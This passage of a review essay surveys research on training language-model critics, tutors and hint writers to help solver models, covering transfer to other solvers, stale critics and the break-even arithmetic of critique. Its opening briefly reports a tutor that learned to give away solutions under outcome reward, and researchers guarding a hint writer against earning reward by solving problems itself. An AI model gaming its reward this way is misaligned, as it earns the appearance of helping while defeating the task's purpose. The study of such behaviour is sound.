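This was not enough to stop the tutor from giving away solutions. A 4B tutor trained with this test alone did so in 61% of conversations. When Macina and colleagues also replaced the reward with a fixed penalty for giving away the solution or making a false statement, the figure fell to 31%. The student's gain was almost the same in both cases, at 0.23 and 0.25 of the possible improvement. Giving away the solution no longer earned the tutor anything, but it cost nothing either, so training left the habit in place. (They trained each version only once.)

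Two critics could produce the same gain with the solver they were trained with, one by supplying solutions and the other by giving useful advice, but then perform very differently with a stronger solver.

Macina and colleagues' trained 27B tutor kept its better teaching behaviour when paired with a simulated student based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had no part in training. A judge model scored the tutor's step-by-step guidance at 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.60 for the untrained tutor, and its avoidance of excessive help at 0.76, compared with 0.52. These scores don't measure whether the student succeeded.

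### Hints without answers

In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether advice without answers can help a stronger solver. They trained a model to write hints, which differ from critiques because they are written before the solver begins. In one problem, the solver has to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The hint is to describe each divisor by the powers of its prime factors. Since 2025 is 3⁴ × 5², the set must include at least one divisor with the full 3⁴ and at least one with the full 5². The solver still has to count the sets that meet this condition.

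Qu and colleagues recognised that a hint writer could earn its reward by solving the problem itself. They instructed it not to reveal the solution and used a judge model to check its hints for answers. For its initial training examples, they also kept a hint only if a model given the hint without the problem failed to produce the right answer in 16 attempts.

The hint writer was trained alongside a Qwen3 solver with 1.7 billion parameters, then tested with o4-mini, a much stronger reasoning model. The hints raised o4-mini's accuracy from 80.38% to 85.83%, which suggests that a suggested method can help even a stronger solver. But the hint writer had first learned from hints written by o4-mini, so some of the methods it suggested may have come from o4-mini itself.

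A solver also needs more skill to use such hints than to use a finished solution. In earlier tests with hints written by o4-mini, Qu and colleagues found that only sufficiently capable solvers benefited. Advice about methods may therefore help stronger solvers more than weaker ones, unless the stronger solvers have already thought of the method.

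## Does a critic overfit to the solver it was trained with?

A critic overfits to its training solver if it gets better at helping that solver in ways that don't help other solvers or that make their results worse. A critic trained on only one solver's mistakes may learn little about the mistakes other solvers make. If it is also rewarded only when that solver succeeds, it may come to favour requests that are easy for that solver and wording that the solver tends to follow. Training by imitation carries only the first risk, while training with outcome reward carries both.

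A smaller gain with a new solver doesn't by itself show that a critic has overfit, because solvers differ in how much any critic can help them. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen open models, without critic training, using each as a critic for every model, including itself. The solver had up to ten attempts at a problem, with feedback after each wrong one. Depending on the set of tasks, the choice of solver explained 77.1% to 96.5% of the variation in gains, and the choice of critic explained 1.3% to 12.4%. That leaves at most about 22% for chance and for how well particular critics and solvers suit each other. Some of the solver's share must reflect how much each model gains from just trying again. The informative experiments therefore hold the solver fixed and change the critic.

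### Practising on one solver's mistakes

A robotics experiment in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies* (2026) isolates the risk that a critic overfits to its solver's mistakes. The critic scores short sequences of actions that a robot's control model proposes, and writes no text. It learns from recorded attempts, so no control model reacts to it during training. A critic trained on recordings of π0.5, the weaker of two control models, raised the success rate of the stronger one, GR00T N1.5, from 71.1% to 73.9%. A critic trained on GR00T's recordings lowered π0.5's success rate from 49.7% to 44.7%, but one trained on data drawn half from each model raised it to 55.3%.

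The paper attributes this to the weaker model's more varied attempts, which include the kinds of action that the stronger model proposes, while the stronger model's attempts leave out much of what the weaker one does. If the same holds for written critiques, a critic trained with a weak solver is less exposed to this risk than one trained with a strong solver. But a robot's movements are a distant analogy, and a stronger language model may also attempt things that a weaker one never tries, such as a long proof.

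There is also some evidence from language models. Gandhi and colleagues trained 8B critics to imitate Claude Opus 4.6. The critic trained on Qwen3-Next's own runs raised Qwen3-Next's score by 6.2 points, while the critic trained only on CWM-32B's runs raised it by 3.6. Both critics had the same teacher, so the difference should come from the runs or from chance.

Polezhaev and colleagues found that a critic transferred less consistently to other solvers and tasks if, during training, the solver chose when to ask for advice instead of being paused at random steps. Both critics did about equally well on the task they were trained on. They suggest that solvers ask for help in different situations, so a critic trained only on one solver's requests is unprepared for another's. They give no figures for this comparison.

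### Advice that the solver can carry out

The risk of overfitting to the solver's reactions is harder to avoid, because outcome reward is partly meant to adapt the critic to the solver. Kim and colleagues' work on writing and research reports shows why a critic might need to adapt. They gave a Qwen3-8B solver two critiques of the same martial-arts story, one from an untrained Qwen3-8B critic and one from an untrained Qwen3-32B critic. The smaller critic recommended separate additions, such as a former rival and a larger part for the mentor, and the solver made most of them. The larger critic proposed a redesign in which the symbolism, the rival, the climax and the ending all had to fit together. The solver added a few symbols but did not connect the rival to the climax.

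A judge model rated the larger critic's critique 9.00 out of 10 and the smaller critic's 8.33. But the revision followed the smaller critic's critique more closely, scoring 8.75 compared with 3.50 for the larger critic's. This case and three others show that a critique can be good in general and still be of little use to one solver. Kim and colleagues picked the four cases because they show this pattern, so we can't infer from them how common it is.

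The reward in that study, TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), is meant to favour critiques that are both sound and usable. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, first rates the critique, how far the solver followed it, the resulting improvement, and whether everything stayed faithful to the task. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and only this score is used as the reward. GRPO compares four critiques of each draft.

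A critic could overfit to the judge as well as to the solver. As a check, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions with the same instructions. The two judges shared a top choice for 89.5% of the prompts, counting ties, and agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that both ranked. The reward therefore isn't peculiar to one judge, though two language models can share preferences that human readers don't have.

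With TAIScore, one critique raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score by 2.78 points, from 72.33 to 75.11. The solver gained 0.97 points when it revised with no critique, 1.01 when every draft got the same general advice, and 0.55 when each draft got a critique written for a different draft.

This last control rules out one kind of overfitting, in which the critic learns a tone or format that prompts Qwen3-8B to revise more carefully, whatever the advice is. If that had happened, shuffled critiques would have worked nearly as well as the right ones, but they did worse than no critique at all. The control doesn't show whether the right critique would help another solver, because Qwen3-8B did all the revising.

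### Three critics for one solver

To test whether a critic overfits to its solver, Kim and colleagues trained three critics from the same Qwen3-8B model, with the same procedure and budget but different solvers: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They then used each critic to help Qwen3-8B.

Kim and colleagues measured the benefit indirectly. Qwen3-8B wrote drafts and revised them with a critic's advice, and a judge that could not see the critiques picked the revisions that were better than the drafts. The solver then trained on 6,000 of these draft-revision pairs with DPO, which made it more likely to write the revised version straight away. The scores are for the solver working alone after this training. The next table compares the three critics with others from the same study and includes the gain from a single revision where they report it.

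| Critic that helps Qwen3-8B | Gain from one revision | Gain after training on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| TAIScore, trained with Llama-3.2-3B | – | 2.29 |
| TAIScore, trained with Qwen3-4B | – | 2.75 |
| TAIScore, trained with Qwen3-8B (matched) | 2.78 | 3.63 |
| Reward for the quality of the critique alone | 1.90 | 2.85 |
| Reward for a better revision alone | 2.11 | 3.30 |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained | 1.49 | 3.08 |

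The critic trained with Llama-3.2-3B retained 63% of the matched critic's gain (2.29 of 3.63), and the critic trained with Qwen3-4B retained 76%. Most of the benefit therefore carried over, but a critic trained with the solver it serves was still clearly better. Llama-3.2-3B is smaller than Qwen3-4B and from a different family, so it is unclear from this comparison whether size or family made its critic less useful.

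These shares probably overstate how much of the critics' skill transferred. The judge removed revisions that were no better than the draft, so a critic's bad advice had little effect on its result. Training on second attempts made without a critique would also have produced some of the gain. In the single-revision test, revising without a critique gave 35% of the matched critic's gain. If the same proportion applies here, about 1.3 of the 3.63 points did not come from critiques, and the retained shares fall to roughly 43% and 63%. This is only an estimate, because Kim and colleagues did not train the solver on revisions made without a critique.

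In the lower half of the table, one critic was rewarded for the quality of its critiques, as rated by the judge, regardless of what the solver did next. Its gain was 2.85 points, slightly more than that of either critic trained on another solver's reactions. An untrained gpt-oss-120B also did better than those two critics. Training on another solver's reactions thus brought no advantage over ignoring reactions altogether. The comparison is imperfect because the critic rewarded for quality trained on Qwen3-8B's own drafts and its judge used different criteria. Kim and colleagues also trained each critic only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

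Figures from Polezhaev and colleagues allow a similar calculation in the opposite direction, from a larger training solver to a smaller one. In side experiments with supplied passages, Qwen3-4B received one critique at step 5. It scored 33.69% with the critic trained with Qwen3-4B itself and 30.50% with a critic trained with Qwen3.8-27B. Its score without a critic in the main tests was 21.56%, so the gains are 12.1 and 8.9 points, and the second is about 74% of the first. Each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the true share could be well above or below 74%. Step 5 was also the best of the four steps they list for the matched critic.

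### The same solver after more training

The largest loss in any of these experiments came from a solver with the same size, family and starting weights as the training solver. Polezhaev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, the solver used to train Caddie's critics, directly on MuSiQue questions with supplied passages until it stopped improving. They then froze it and trained a new critic with it. The next table compares that critic with the earlier ones.

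| Success rate (%) | Supplied passages | Wikipedia search |
|---|---|---|
| Original solver, no critic | 21.56 | 10.38 |
| Original solver, old critic | 46.88 | 21.13 |
| Further-trained solver, no critic | 49.69 | 19.69 |
| Further-trained solver, old critic | 51.69 | 24.44 |
| Further-trained solver, new critic | 63.56 | 23.38 |

With supplied passages, the old critic raised the original solver's score by 25.31 points. It raised the further-trained solver's score by 2.00 points, while the new critic raised it by 13.88. The old critic's retained share is therefore 14% (2.00 / 13.88), far below the shares for critics that moved between different models. Both critics trained for 2,000 steps, and the new one compared eight critiques at a time instead of 16, so a larger training budget does not explain its lead.

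On Wikipedia the order reverses, with the old critic adding 4.75 points and the new one 3.69. The gap of about one point is smaller than the standard error of either gain (1.83 and 1.67 points). The new critic had also trained only with supplied passages, while the old one had presumably trained on Wikipedia with an earlier solver, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the solver from the effect of the search setting.

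A change of setting can cancel the benefit of pairing a critic with the solver it was trained with. In a side experiment, a critic trained with Qwen3.8-27B on supplied passages advised the same solver on Wikipedia, where the solver could ask for advice at most once. The solver scored 20.94%, compared with 26.69% without a critic in the main tests.

### Had the solver already learned the lesson?

The old critic's small gain with supplied passages looks like overfitting, but the critic may instead have learned lessons that would help almost any solver, and that this solver had already learned through further training. The scores give some support to this explanation, since the further-trained solver reached 49.69% alone, while the original solver reached 46.88% with the critic's help. The critic and the solver had also trained on the same kind of question for the same reward, so they could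 easily have learned much the same things.

The translation advisor of Asawa and colleagues likewise did little for GPT-5, which already knew most of what it could teach.

Neither a lack of room for improvement nor the solver's accuracy explains the old critic's failure. The further-trained solver already gets about half the questions right, but it still gained 13.88 points with the new critic. Qwen3.8-27B, which has a similar accuracy of 46.63% alone, gained 9.31 points with the old critic.

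The result for Qwen3.8-27B is also evidence against the narrowest kind of overfitting, in which the old critic learned only the quirks of the original Qwen3-4B. Such a critic should have done little for Qwen3.8-27B or Kimi K3, but the old critic helped both, despite their quite different training histories. It failed with a descendant of the solver it was trained with, which would be expected if that descendant had learned what the critic advises and the other models had not.

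The Wikipedia column also fits this, though less clearly. The solver was further trained only with supplied passages, so it had less chance to learn what a critic trained on Wikipedia could add. The old critic still raised the solver's score there by 4.75 points.

However, the matching scores don't prove that the critic and the further training taught the same lessons, because the original solver with its critic and the further-trained solver alone could be answering different questions correctly. If so, further training may have changed how the solver responds to the old critic's wording, and the loss would come from the critic having overfit to the solver's earlier reactions. Comparing the two sets of correct answers would help settle this. Another test would be to give the new critic to Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-27B. A large gain would mean that the new critic had learned better general lessons,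 and a small gain would mean that its lessons suit only the solver it trained with. Polezhaev and colleagues report neither test.

The two explanations have much the same implications for deciding when to retrain a critic. After its solver has trained on the same task, a critic may add almost nothing to that solver's performance, even though it still helps other models.

### More searching for one solver, less for another

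A critic can avoid overfitting if it responds to the state of the work instead of assuming that a new solver shares its training solver's usual weakness. Polezhaev and colleagues looked for this behavior in DeepDive, the web-research task, using the critic trained on Wikipedia search. They sorted the critic's advice by type and compared runs that received each type with runs on the same questions without a critic.

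The critic had trained only with Qwen3-4B, which tends to stop searching before it has enough evidence and benefited most from advice to make a specific further search. Qwen3.8-27B tends to keep searching after it has found the answer, and it benefited most from advice to answer with the evidence it had. If the critic had simply learned to compensate for the smaller solver stopping early, it would have advised the larger solver to search even more.

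Polezhaev and colleagues point out that the comparison is descriptive. Advice came only when the solver requested it, and the critic's recommendation depended on the state of the run. A good critic recommends answering when the solver already has enough evidence, and such runs are likely to succeed anyway. The runs without a critic may never have gathered that much evidence. Measuring the effect of the advice itself would require pausing each solver at the same states and randomly assigning one of the two kinds of advice.

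### When the solver keeps learning

If a solver's further training can make its critic outdated, the problem should be worst when the two work together throughout that training. *No More Stale Feedback* addresses this with ECHO, a method that updates both models at every step. The solver attempts a task, the critic writes eight critiques of the attempt, and the solver tries again once for each critique. Both models then learn from the results.

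The critic's reward depends on the solver's score before the critique, s₀, and after it, s₁:

r = ln( (1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1) ).

A rise in the solver's score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic a reward of 0.05, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. This is meant to train the critic to keep catching the small faults that remain once the solver is good. GRPO removes much of this difference because it rescales the rewards within each group, and all eight critiques in a group start from the same s₀, but differences among high-scoring attempts still get more weight. When the reward was the plain difference in scores, the solver's final score was 3.3 points lower on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 4.3 points lower on SciWorld, a simulated laboratory.

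The researchers first checked whether the solver's failures change as it learns. They collected failed runs from early, middle and late versions of a Qwen3-4B solver on the same test tasks, had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure, and plotted the descriptions so that similar ones lay close together. The clusters moved between training phases, most clearly in WebShop and in a question-answering task with search, and overlapped more in ALFWorld and SciWorld. The plots were made with t-SNE, which can distort the distances between clusters, so they show that the failures changed but not by how much.

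The critic's advice also became more specific. Gemini 2.5 Pro classed 62% of the early critiques in WebShop as general guidance and 13% as pointing to a precise error. By the late phase, the figures were 9% and 42%. SciWorld showed the same shift. Early on, the solver often failed at basic interaction with the environment, so it needed advice on procedure. Later failures were more often planning errors, which general advice would not fix.

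For the main test, the researchers then froze the critic and kept everything else the same. The table shows the solver's final scores.

| Qwen3-4B solver | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| Trained with a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| Trained with an updated critic (ECHO) | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

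Freezing the critic lowered the solver's score by 5.5 to 14.3 points. The average loss is 8.3 points, although *No More Stale Feedback* reports 9.25. On ALFWorld and SciWorld, the solver did worse after training with a frozen critic than after training with none. When the solver was Qwen2.5-7B, a frozen critic was again worse than none on SciWorld, but better than none on ALFWorld.

The paper attributes these losses to outdated feedback. But the frozen critic seems to have stayed as it was at the start of the run, so it would never have learned to give advice on these tasks. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of an outdated critic from that of an untrained one. To do that, the researchers would have to train the critic for part of the run and then freeze it. The best evidence of outdated advice comes from the WebShop training curves, where the solver with the frozen critic did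 well early on and then slowed. A critic that was merely poor should have held the solver back from the beginning.

Kim and colleagues compare a critic trained only with the original Qwen3-8B solver to one that is updated as the solver changes. In the first version, the solver trains on 6,000 revisions in a single stage. In the second, they divide the same amount of data into three rounds, and in each round the critic adapts to the current solver before the solver trains again. The solver's final score on WritingBench was 75.96 with the fixed critic and 76.72 with the updated one. The solver started at 72.33, so the fixed critic produced 83% of the gain achieved with the updated critic. On 50 prompts, human readers preferred the version with the updated critic in 36 cases and the other in 5.

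This comparison has a weakness too, because the solver also trained in three rounds instead of one. In the later rounds, it learned from revisions of its own recent drafts, which could help even if the critic stayed the same. Training the solver for three rounds with an unchanged critic would separate the two effects, but Kim and colleagues don't include that version.

How much usefulness a critic loses probably depends on how much training has changed the solver. In the writing experiment, training raised the solver's score by only a few points, and an unchanged critic provided most of the benefit. In the Caddie experiment, training more than doubled the solver's success rate on the task the critic had learned, and the old critic became nearly useless.

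As a solver trains, a frozen critic may still be able to rank its answers after the critic's advice on how to improve them has stopped helping. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tracks a frozen critic that only scores answers. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a right answer higher than a wrong one, showed no significant trend in five of six training runs. In the sixth, AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.932 as the solver almost stopped finishing its answers, which gave the critic a kind of text it had never seen. The best cut-off score between right and wrong answers did shift, ranging from 0.33 to 0.64 in the other five runs, so a fixed threshold would have misjudged more answers over time.

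## Why is a stronger solver harder to help?

A stronger solver makes fewer mistakes, so a critic has fewer wrong answers to fix and more chances to make the solver change a correct one to a wrong one. This alone could explain why GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B often gained less than weaker solvers. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to find. However, a stronger solver may make better use of a good critique.

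### The break-even point

Xie and colleagues model a round of critique with two probabilities. Let k be the probability that a correct answer stays correct after the revision, and r the probability that a wrong answer becomes correct. If the solver starts with a share a of correct answers, it ends with

a′ = a · k + (1 − a) · r.

One of their simulations sets k = 0.9 and r = 0.3. With those values, four solvers would fare as follows:

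| Correct before (%) | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| 50 | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| 75 | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
| 90 | 81 | 3 | 84 |

The critic is equally reliable in every row, yet it adds 26 points for the weakest solver and costs the strongest one 6. The break-even point is the starting score at which a′ equals a:

a* = r / (r + 1 − k).

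Here it is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. (Vasudev and colleagues' formula for interrupted agents gives the same condition in terms of the failure rate.) For a solver that is right 90% of the time, r must be more than nine times 1 − k, the probability of spoiling a correct answer. For one that is right 98% of the time, r must be more than 49 times 1 − k.

More rounds don't remove the limit. If k and r stay the same, each round moves accuracy 40% of the way to the break-even point, whether it starts above or below it. The solver that starts at 10% goes to 36%, 52% and 61%, while the one that starts at 90% drops to 84% and then 80%. A system can avoid the loss by using tests to choose between the draft and the revision. In that case k is effectively 1, and the gain can be at most the share of answers that were initially wrong.

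Xie and colleagues chose those probabilities for a simulation, but their results on CodeContests allow an estimate of the real ones. The next table shows the share of initially wrong programs that were repaired and the share of initially working programs that were broken after one critique.

| Solver and critic | Solved alone (%) | Wrong programs repaired (%) | Working programs broken (%) | Break-even point (%) |
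|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training solver, untrained critic | 7.9 | 2.5 | 23.1 | 10 |
| Training solver, CTRL critic | 7.9 | 5.1 | 10.8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o, untrained critic | 20.6 | 4.4 | 18.8 | 19 |
| GPT-4o, CTRL critic | 20.6 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 34 |

GPT-4o's starting score is just above the break-even point for the untrained critic, which is why that critic slightly lowered the score. Training the critic raised the break-even point well above GPT-4o's starting score.

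With the trained critic, the two solvers also repair and break programs at similar rates. If GPT-4o had matched the training solver's rates, it would have gained 1.9 points from one critique. It gained 2.4, compared with 3.9 for the training solver. GPT-4o's higher starting score is enough to explain its smaller gain, without any overfitting by the critic. After five critiques, the same calculation predicts a gain of 5.7 points. GPT-4o gained 4.8 and the training solver 8.4, so the starting score explains about three-quarters of the difference. These estimates are rough because the training solver had few working programs to break.

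*A2utoLPBench* (Ren, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one pair of models falls on both sides of the break-even point. The task is to solve linear programming problems described in words, such as finding the cheapest mix of foods that meets nutritional requirements. The solver writes a Python program to compute the answer. An untrained critic reads the problem, the program and its output, then agrees or disagrees and gives a short reason. This repeats for up to three rounds.

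When MiMo-V2.5 was both solver and critic, its correct answers rose from 7 to 13 on 53 hard problems but fell from 52 to 48 on 53 easy ones. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to the critic, which sometimes objected to correct programs. The runs with a critic also added a short guide to linear programming to the solver's prompt, so the critic may not account for the whole change. A solver with a nearly perfect score does not always get worse with a critic. MiMo-V2.5 solved all 53 easy problems when DeepSeek-V4 was the critic.

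### Why both probabilities depend on the solver

It is tempting to treat k and r as properties of the critic, but both depend on the solver too. To repair a wrong answer, the critic has to notice that it is wrong and the solver has to fix it. If the critic flags a wrong answer with probability f and the solver then mends it with probability m,

r = f · m.

A correct answer survives if the critic approves it, or if the solver keeps it despite the criticism. If the critic approves a correct answer with probability t, and the solver holds on to a wrongly criticised one with probability h,

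k = t + (1 − t) · h.

(Both formulas assume that the solver leaves an approved answer alone.)

Suppose that f = 0.6, m = 0.5, t = 0.8 and h = 0.5, which give r = 0.3 and k = 0.9, as in the simulation. Suppose also that the critic notices a stronger solver's errors only half as often (f = 0.3), but that this solver fixes more of the flagged errors (m = 0.8) and keeps more of its correct answers (h = 0.75). Then r falls to 0.24, but k rises to 0.95, and the break-even point rises from 75% to 83%. If h had stayed at 0.5, the break-even point would have fallen to 71%. Whether a critic suits a stronger solver better or worse therefore depends on the sizes of these opposing changes, which only experiments can measure.

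The solver's knowledge matters too, as with the advice about Kalamang that GPT-5 hardly needed.

### Are a stronger solver's errors harder to find?

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models detect each other's mistakes. Fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, served as both solvers and checkers on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about written passages. The checkers had no special training. They wrote out their reasoning and then judged each answer correct or incorrect, without seeing the reference answer.

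The checkers caught a far smaller share of errors as the solvers got stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison uses only problems that every solver got wrong at least once, so harder problems alone do not explain the drop. The checkers' ability to recognise correct answers changed much less, improving slightly as the solvers got stronger.

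The drop from 68% to 17% may overstate the effect of the solver's strength, because the checker is from the same model family as the stronger solver, and models tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own. But the same pattern appeared for nearly all the checkers and in all three subjects. It also held when Zhou and colleagues changed the instructions, tested reasoning models and used a checker with 235 billion parameters.

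If the solver fixes half of the flagged errors and k is 0.9, a drop of that size in f, from 0.68 to 0.17, would lower the break-even point from 77% to 46%. To make up for the drop, the stronger solver would have to fix flagged errors four times as often as the weaker one, which is impossible if the weaker solver already fixes more than a quarter of them.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in the mistakes that solvers make. A weak solver often contradicts itself or makes another error visible on the surface, while a strong solver may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound. When they had a separate model look for surface errors, it found fewer in the stronger solvers' answers.

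Even a strong solver fails many hard problems, so a critic has more errors to catch on them. But the critic is also more likely to reject correct answers. Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, and on hard problems their own solution is more likely to be wrong. In the hard group, the checker had made such a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it wrongly rejected an answer. In the terms used above, t falls, so k falls unless the solver keeps its answer despite the false criticism.

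Using a more capable checker had limited benefit. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected) levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o was also little better than Qwen2.5-7B at checking strong solvers, because both missed most of their errors. Checking helped weaker solvers more. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o reduced Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

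These verdicts came without advice, so they measure only part of a critic's job. The solvers are also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Those models' errors may be even harder to notice, but that is an extrapolation.

A critic that is smaller than its solver can also fail during training. In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained a generator to write reasoning traces in the style of a particular model family, and a critic to tell genuine traces from generated ones. The first critic was smaller than the generator and learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It still scored well on pairs it hadn't trained on, but the generator learned nothing from its verdicts. Wang then made the critic at least as large as the generator.

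This is weak evidence about critics that give advice, because Wang reports no figures for the failure and judging whether a trace is genuine is different from judging whether it is correct. Small critics have helped much larger solvers when training rewarded them for finding errors. But the failure is a useful warning that high accuracy on unseen examples doesn't guarantee that a critic has learned anything a solver can use.

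### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

If stronger solvers make different mistakes, a critic might learn to find them by training on those solvers' answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* using judges, which choose the better of two answers but give no advice. They divided solvers into two groups by their scores on DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. The weaker, mostly older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the stronger, mostly newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

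Singh and colleagues trained three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B) as judges on explanations written by GPT-4o, using imitation, DPO and a combination of the two. Each test pair had one correct and one wrong answer from the same solver. A judge got credit only if it chose the correct answer both when it came first and when it came second, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The weaker and stronger solvers answered the same questions, and no judge saw answers from the model it was built on. The table averages the results over the three models and, for the trained judges, the three training methods.

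| Judge's accuracy on new questions (%) | Weaker solvers' answers | Stronger solvers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 | 31.6 |
| Trained on weaker solvers' answers | 54.5 | 50.9 |
| Trained on stronger solvers' answers | 53.4 | 55.0 |

All nine judges trained on weaker solvers' answers did worse on stronger solvers' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The drop probably comes from the answers being harder to judge, although Singh and colleagues present it as a failure to generalise. Untrained judges lost almost as much, 3.5 points on average compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. What the trained judges had learned also carried over well, improving accuracy by 19.4 points on weaker solvers' answers and by 19.3 on stronger solvers' answers.

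Practice on stronger solvers' answers still improved all nine judges on such answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and by 4.1 on average. (The paper's text attributes the largest gain to Mistral-24B, but its scores show that Ministral-8B gained the most.) By this measure, a judge trained on weaker solvers retained 83% of the benefit of one trained on stronger solvers. The last row of the table shows that judges that had practised on stronger solvers' answers did no worse on them than on weaker solvers' answers. Some of the difficulty in finding a strong solver's errors may therefore come from lack of practice.

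On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge in 14 subjects, the effects were smaller. Judges trained on weaker solvers lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on stronger solvers' answers, and retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Updating an old judge was less effective than training a new one. Singh and colleagues took the judges trained with DPO on weaker solvers' answers and trained them for about 1,000 more steps on stronger solvers' answers, compared with about 2,800 steps for a new judge. On those answers, the updated judges scored 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points higher than the old ones, while new judges scored 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points higher. These raw scores don't support their conclusion that the update removes most of a new judge's advantage for two of the three models.

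Unfamiliar questions lowered the judges' accuracy more than unfamiliar solvers did. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was about 5 points lower on new questions than on new answers to questions from the training set. A critic applied to a stronger solver and a new set of problems at once may therefore lose more accuracy from the new problems than from the new solver.

### Larger models follow a critique better

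The evidence so far concerns what a critic notices. Kim and colleagues also measured what the solver does with the advice, using untrained critics on 1,000 writing tasks. In some comparisons they used a larger critic but kept the same draft and reviser. In others they changed only the reviser. The models came from the Qwen3 and Llama families, and the table gives the range of changes on a 10-point scale.

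| Change | Quality of the critique | How far the revision followed it | Improvement over the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic (5 comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger reviser (4 comparisons) | same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

A larger reviser added 0.39 points of improvement on average, compared with 0.09 for a larger critic. A judge model rated the larger critics' critiques more highly, but the revisers followed them no better, and two of the Qwen revisers followed them less closely.

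In the martial-arts story, the better critique was harder to use because its changes had to fit together. In another case, a comparison of two models of wireless earphones, the better critique called for facts that the solver may have lacked. Following the larger critic's advice required Qwen3-8B to give figures for the difference in quick charging, add details of the drivers and tie its claims about noise cancellation to particular uses. The revision mentioned several of these features but didn't consistently give figures or compare the drivers. It scored 2.00 out of 10 for following the critique, while the revision based on the smaller critic's simpler suggestions scored 7.00. A solver with knowledge of the specifications could have made more use of the larger critic's advice.

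This experiment supports a higher m for stronger solvers, but it probably overstates how much they gain from critique. The larger reviser was rewriting a weaker model's draft and might have improved it without a critique, a condition Kim and colleagues don't report. The larger reviser also appears to be the same model that wrote the critique, which could make the advice easier for it to follow. In ordinary use, a stronger solver revises its own draft, which is already better and leaves less room for improvement.

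In the *DeepCritic* experiment, where each solver revised its own answers, Qwen2.5-72B corrected 30% of its wrong answers and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 18%. Although a stronger solver's errors are harder to find, it can therefore correct a larger share of them by using advice better, at least when the critic is good at finding errors.

### A solver that couldn't use the advice

A model that is better at solving problems isn't necessarily better at using criticism. In another test, Ren and colleagues gave five solvers the same untrained critic, MiMo-V2.5, on the 53 hard linear programming problems. MiMo-V2.5 solves only 7 of these problems alone, fewer than any of the five solvers. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in every solver that has it.

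| Solver | Problems solved alone | Problems solved with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 | 11 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 17 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 7 |

Four solvers improved, even though the critic's own model was weaker at the task. It's unclear how much the critic contributed, because these runs also included the guide to linear programming, which Ren and colleagues didn't test separately.

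GPT-5.4 was the exception. The critic objected to its program on 14 problems, and GPT-5.4 reached a correct answer on only two. On the other 12, it either gave the wrong answer again or wrote a program that printed nothing. In one case, the critic pointed out that the program met every nutritional requirement with rice alone. GPT-5.4 changed the quantity slightly but still used only rice. The critic then approved the answer of 9.7, although the correct answer was 10.

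Ren and colleagues conclude that a solver needs a certain level of capability before criticism can help it. But Kimi-K2.5 solved as many problems alone as GPT-5.4 did, and it doubled its score with the critic. The missing capability must be something narrower, such as a tendency to rebuild a program instead of adjusting its numbers. Switching off reasoning may have contributed, since a model that answers at once has little chance to reconsider its approach. Ren and colleagues did not repeat the test with reasoning switched on.

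The critic's advice also didn't cause every failure. On one problem that GPT-5.4 had solved alone, the added guide led the model to write a different program, which crashed. The critic received the empty output and approved it.

Errors that the critic missed limited GPT-5.4 more than poor revisions did. The critic, which was instructed to agree when unsure, accepted GPT-5.4's first program on 39 of the 53 problems. The reported totals imply that 34 of those programs were wrong. Even if GPT-5.4 had fixed every program the critic objected to, it would have solved only 19 problems.

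## Does training with several solvers make a critic more general?

Training a critic with several solvers is an obvious way to keep it from overfitting to one. The critic sees a wider range of mistakes and, with outcome reward, a wider range of reactions to its advice. The evidence that this helps is weak, because the most direct comparison uses only two training solvers and much of the rest comes from models that score attempts without writing advice.

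### The average solver or the worst one

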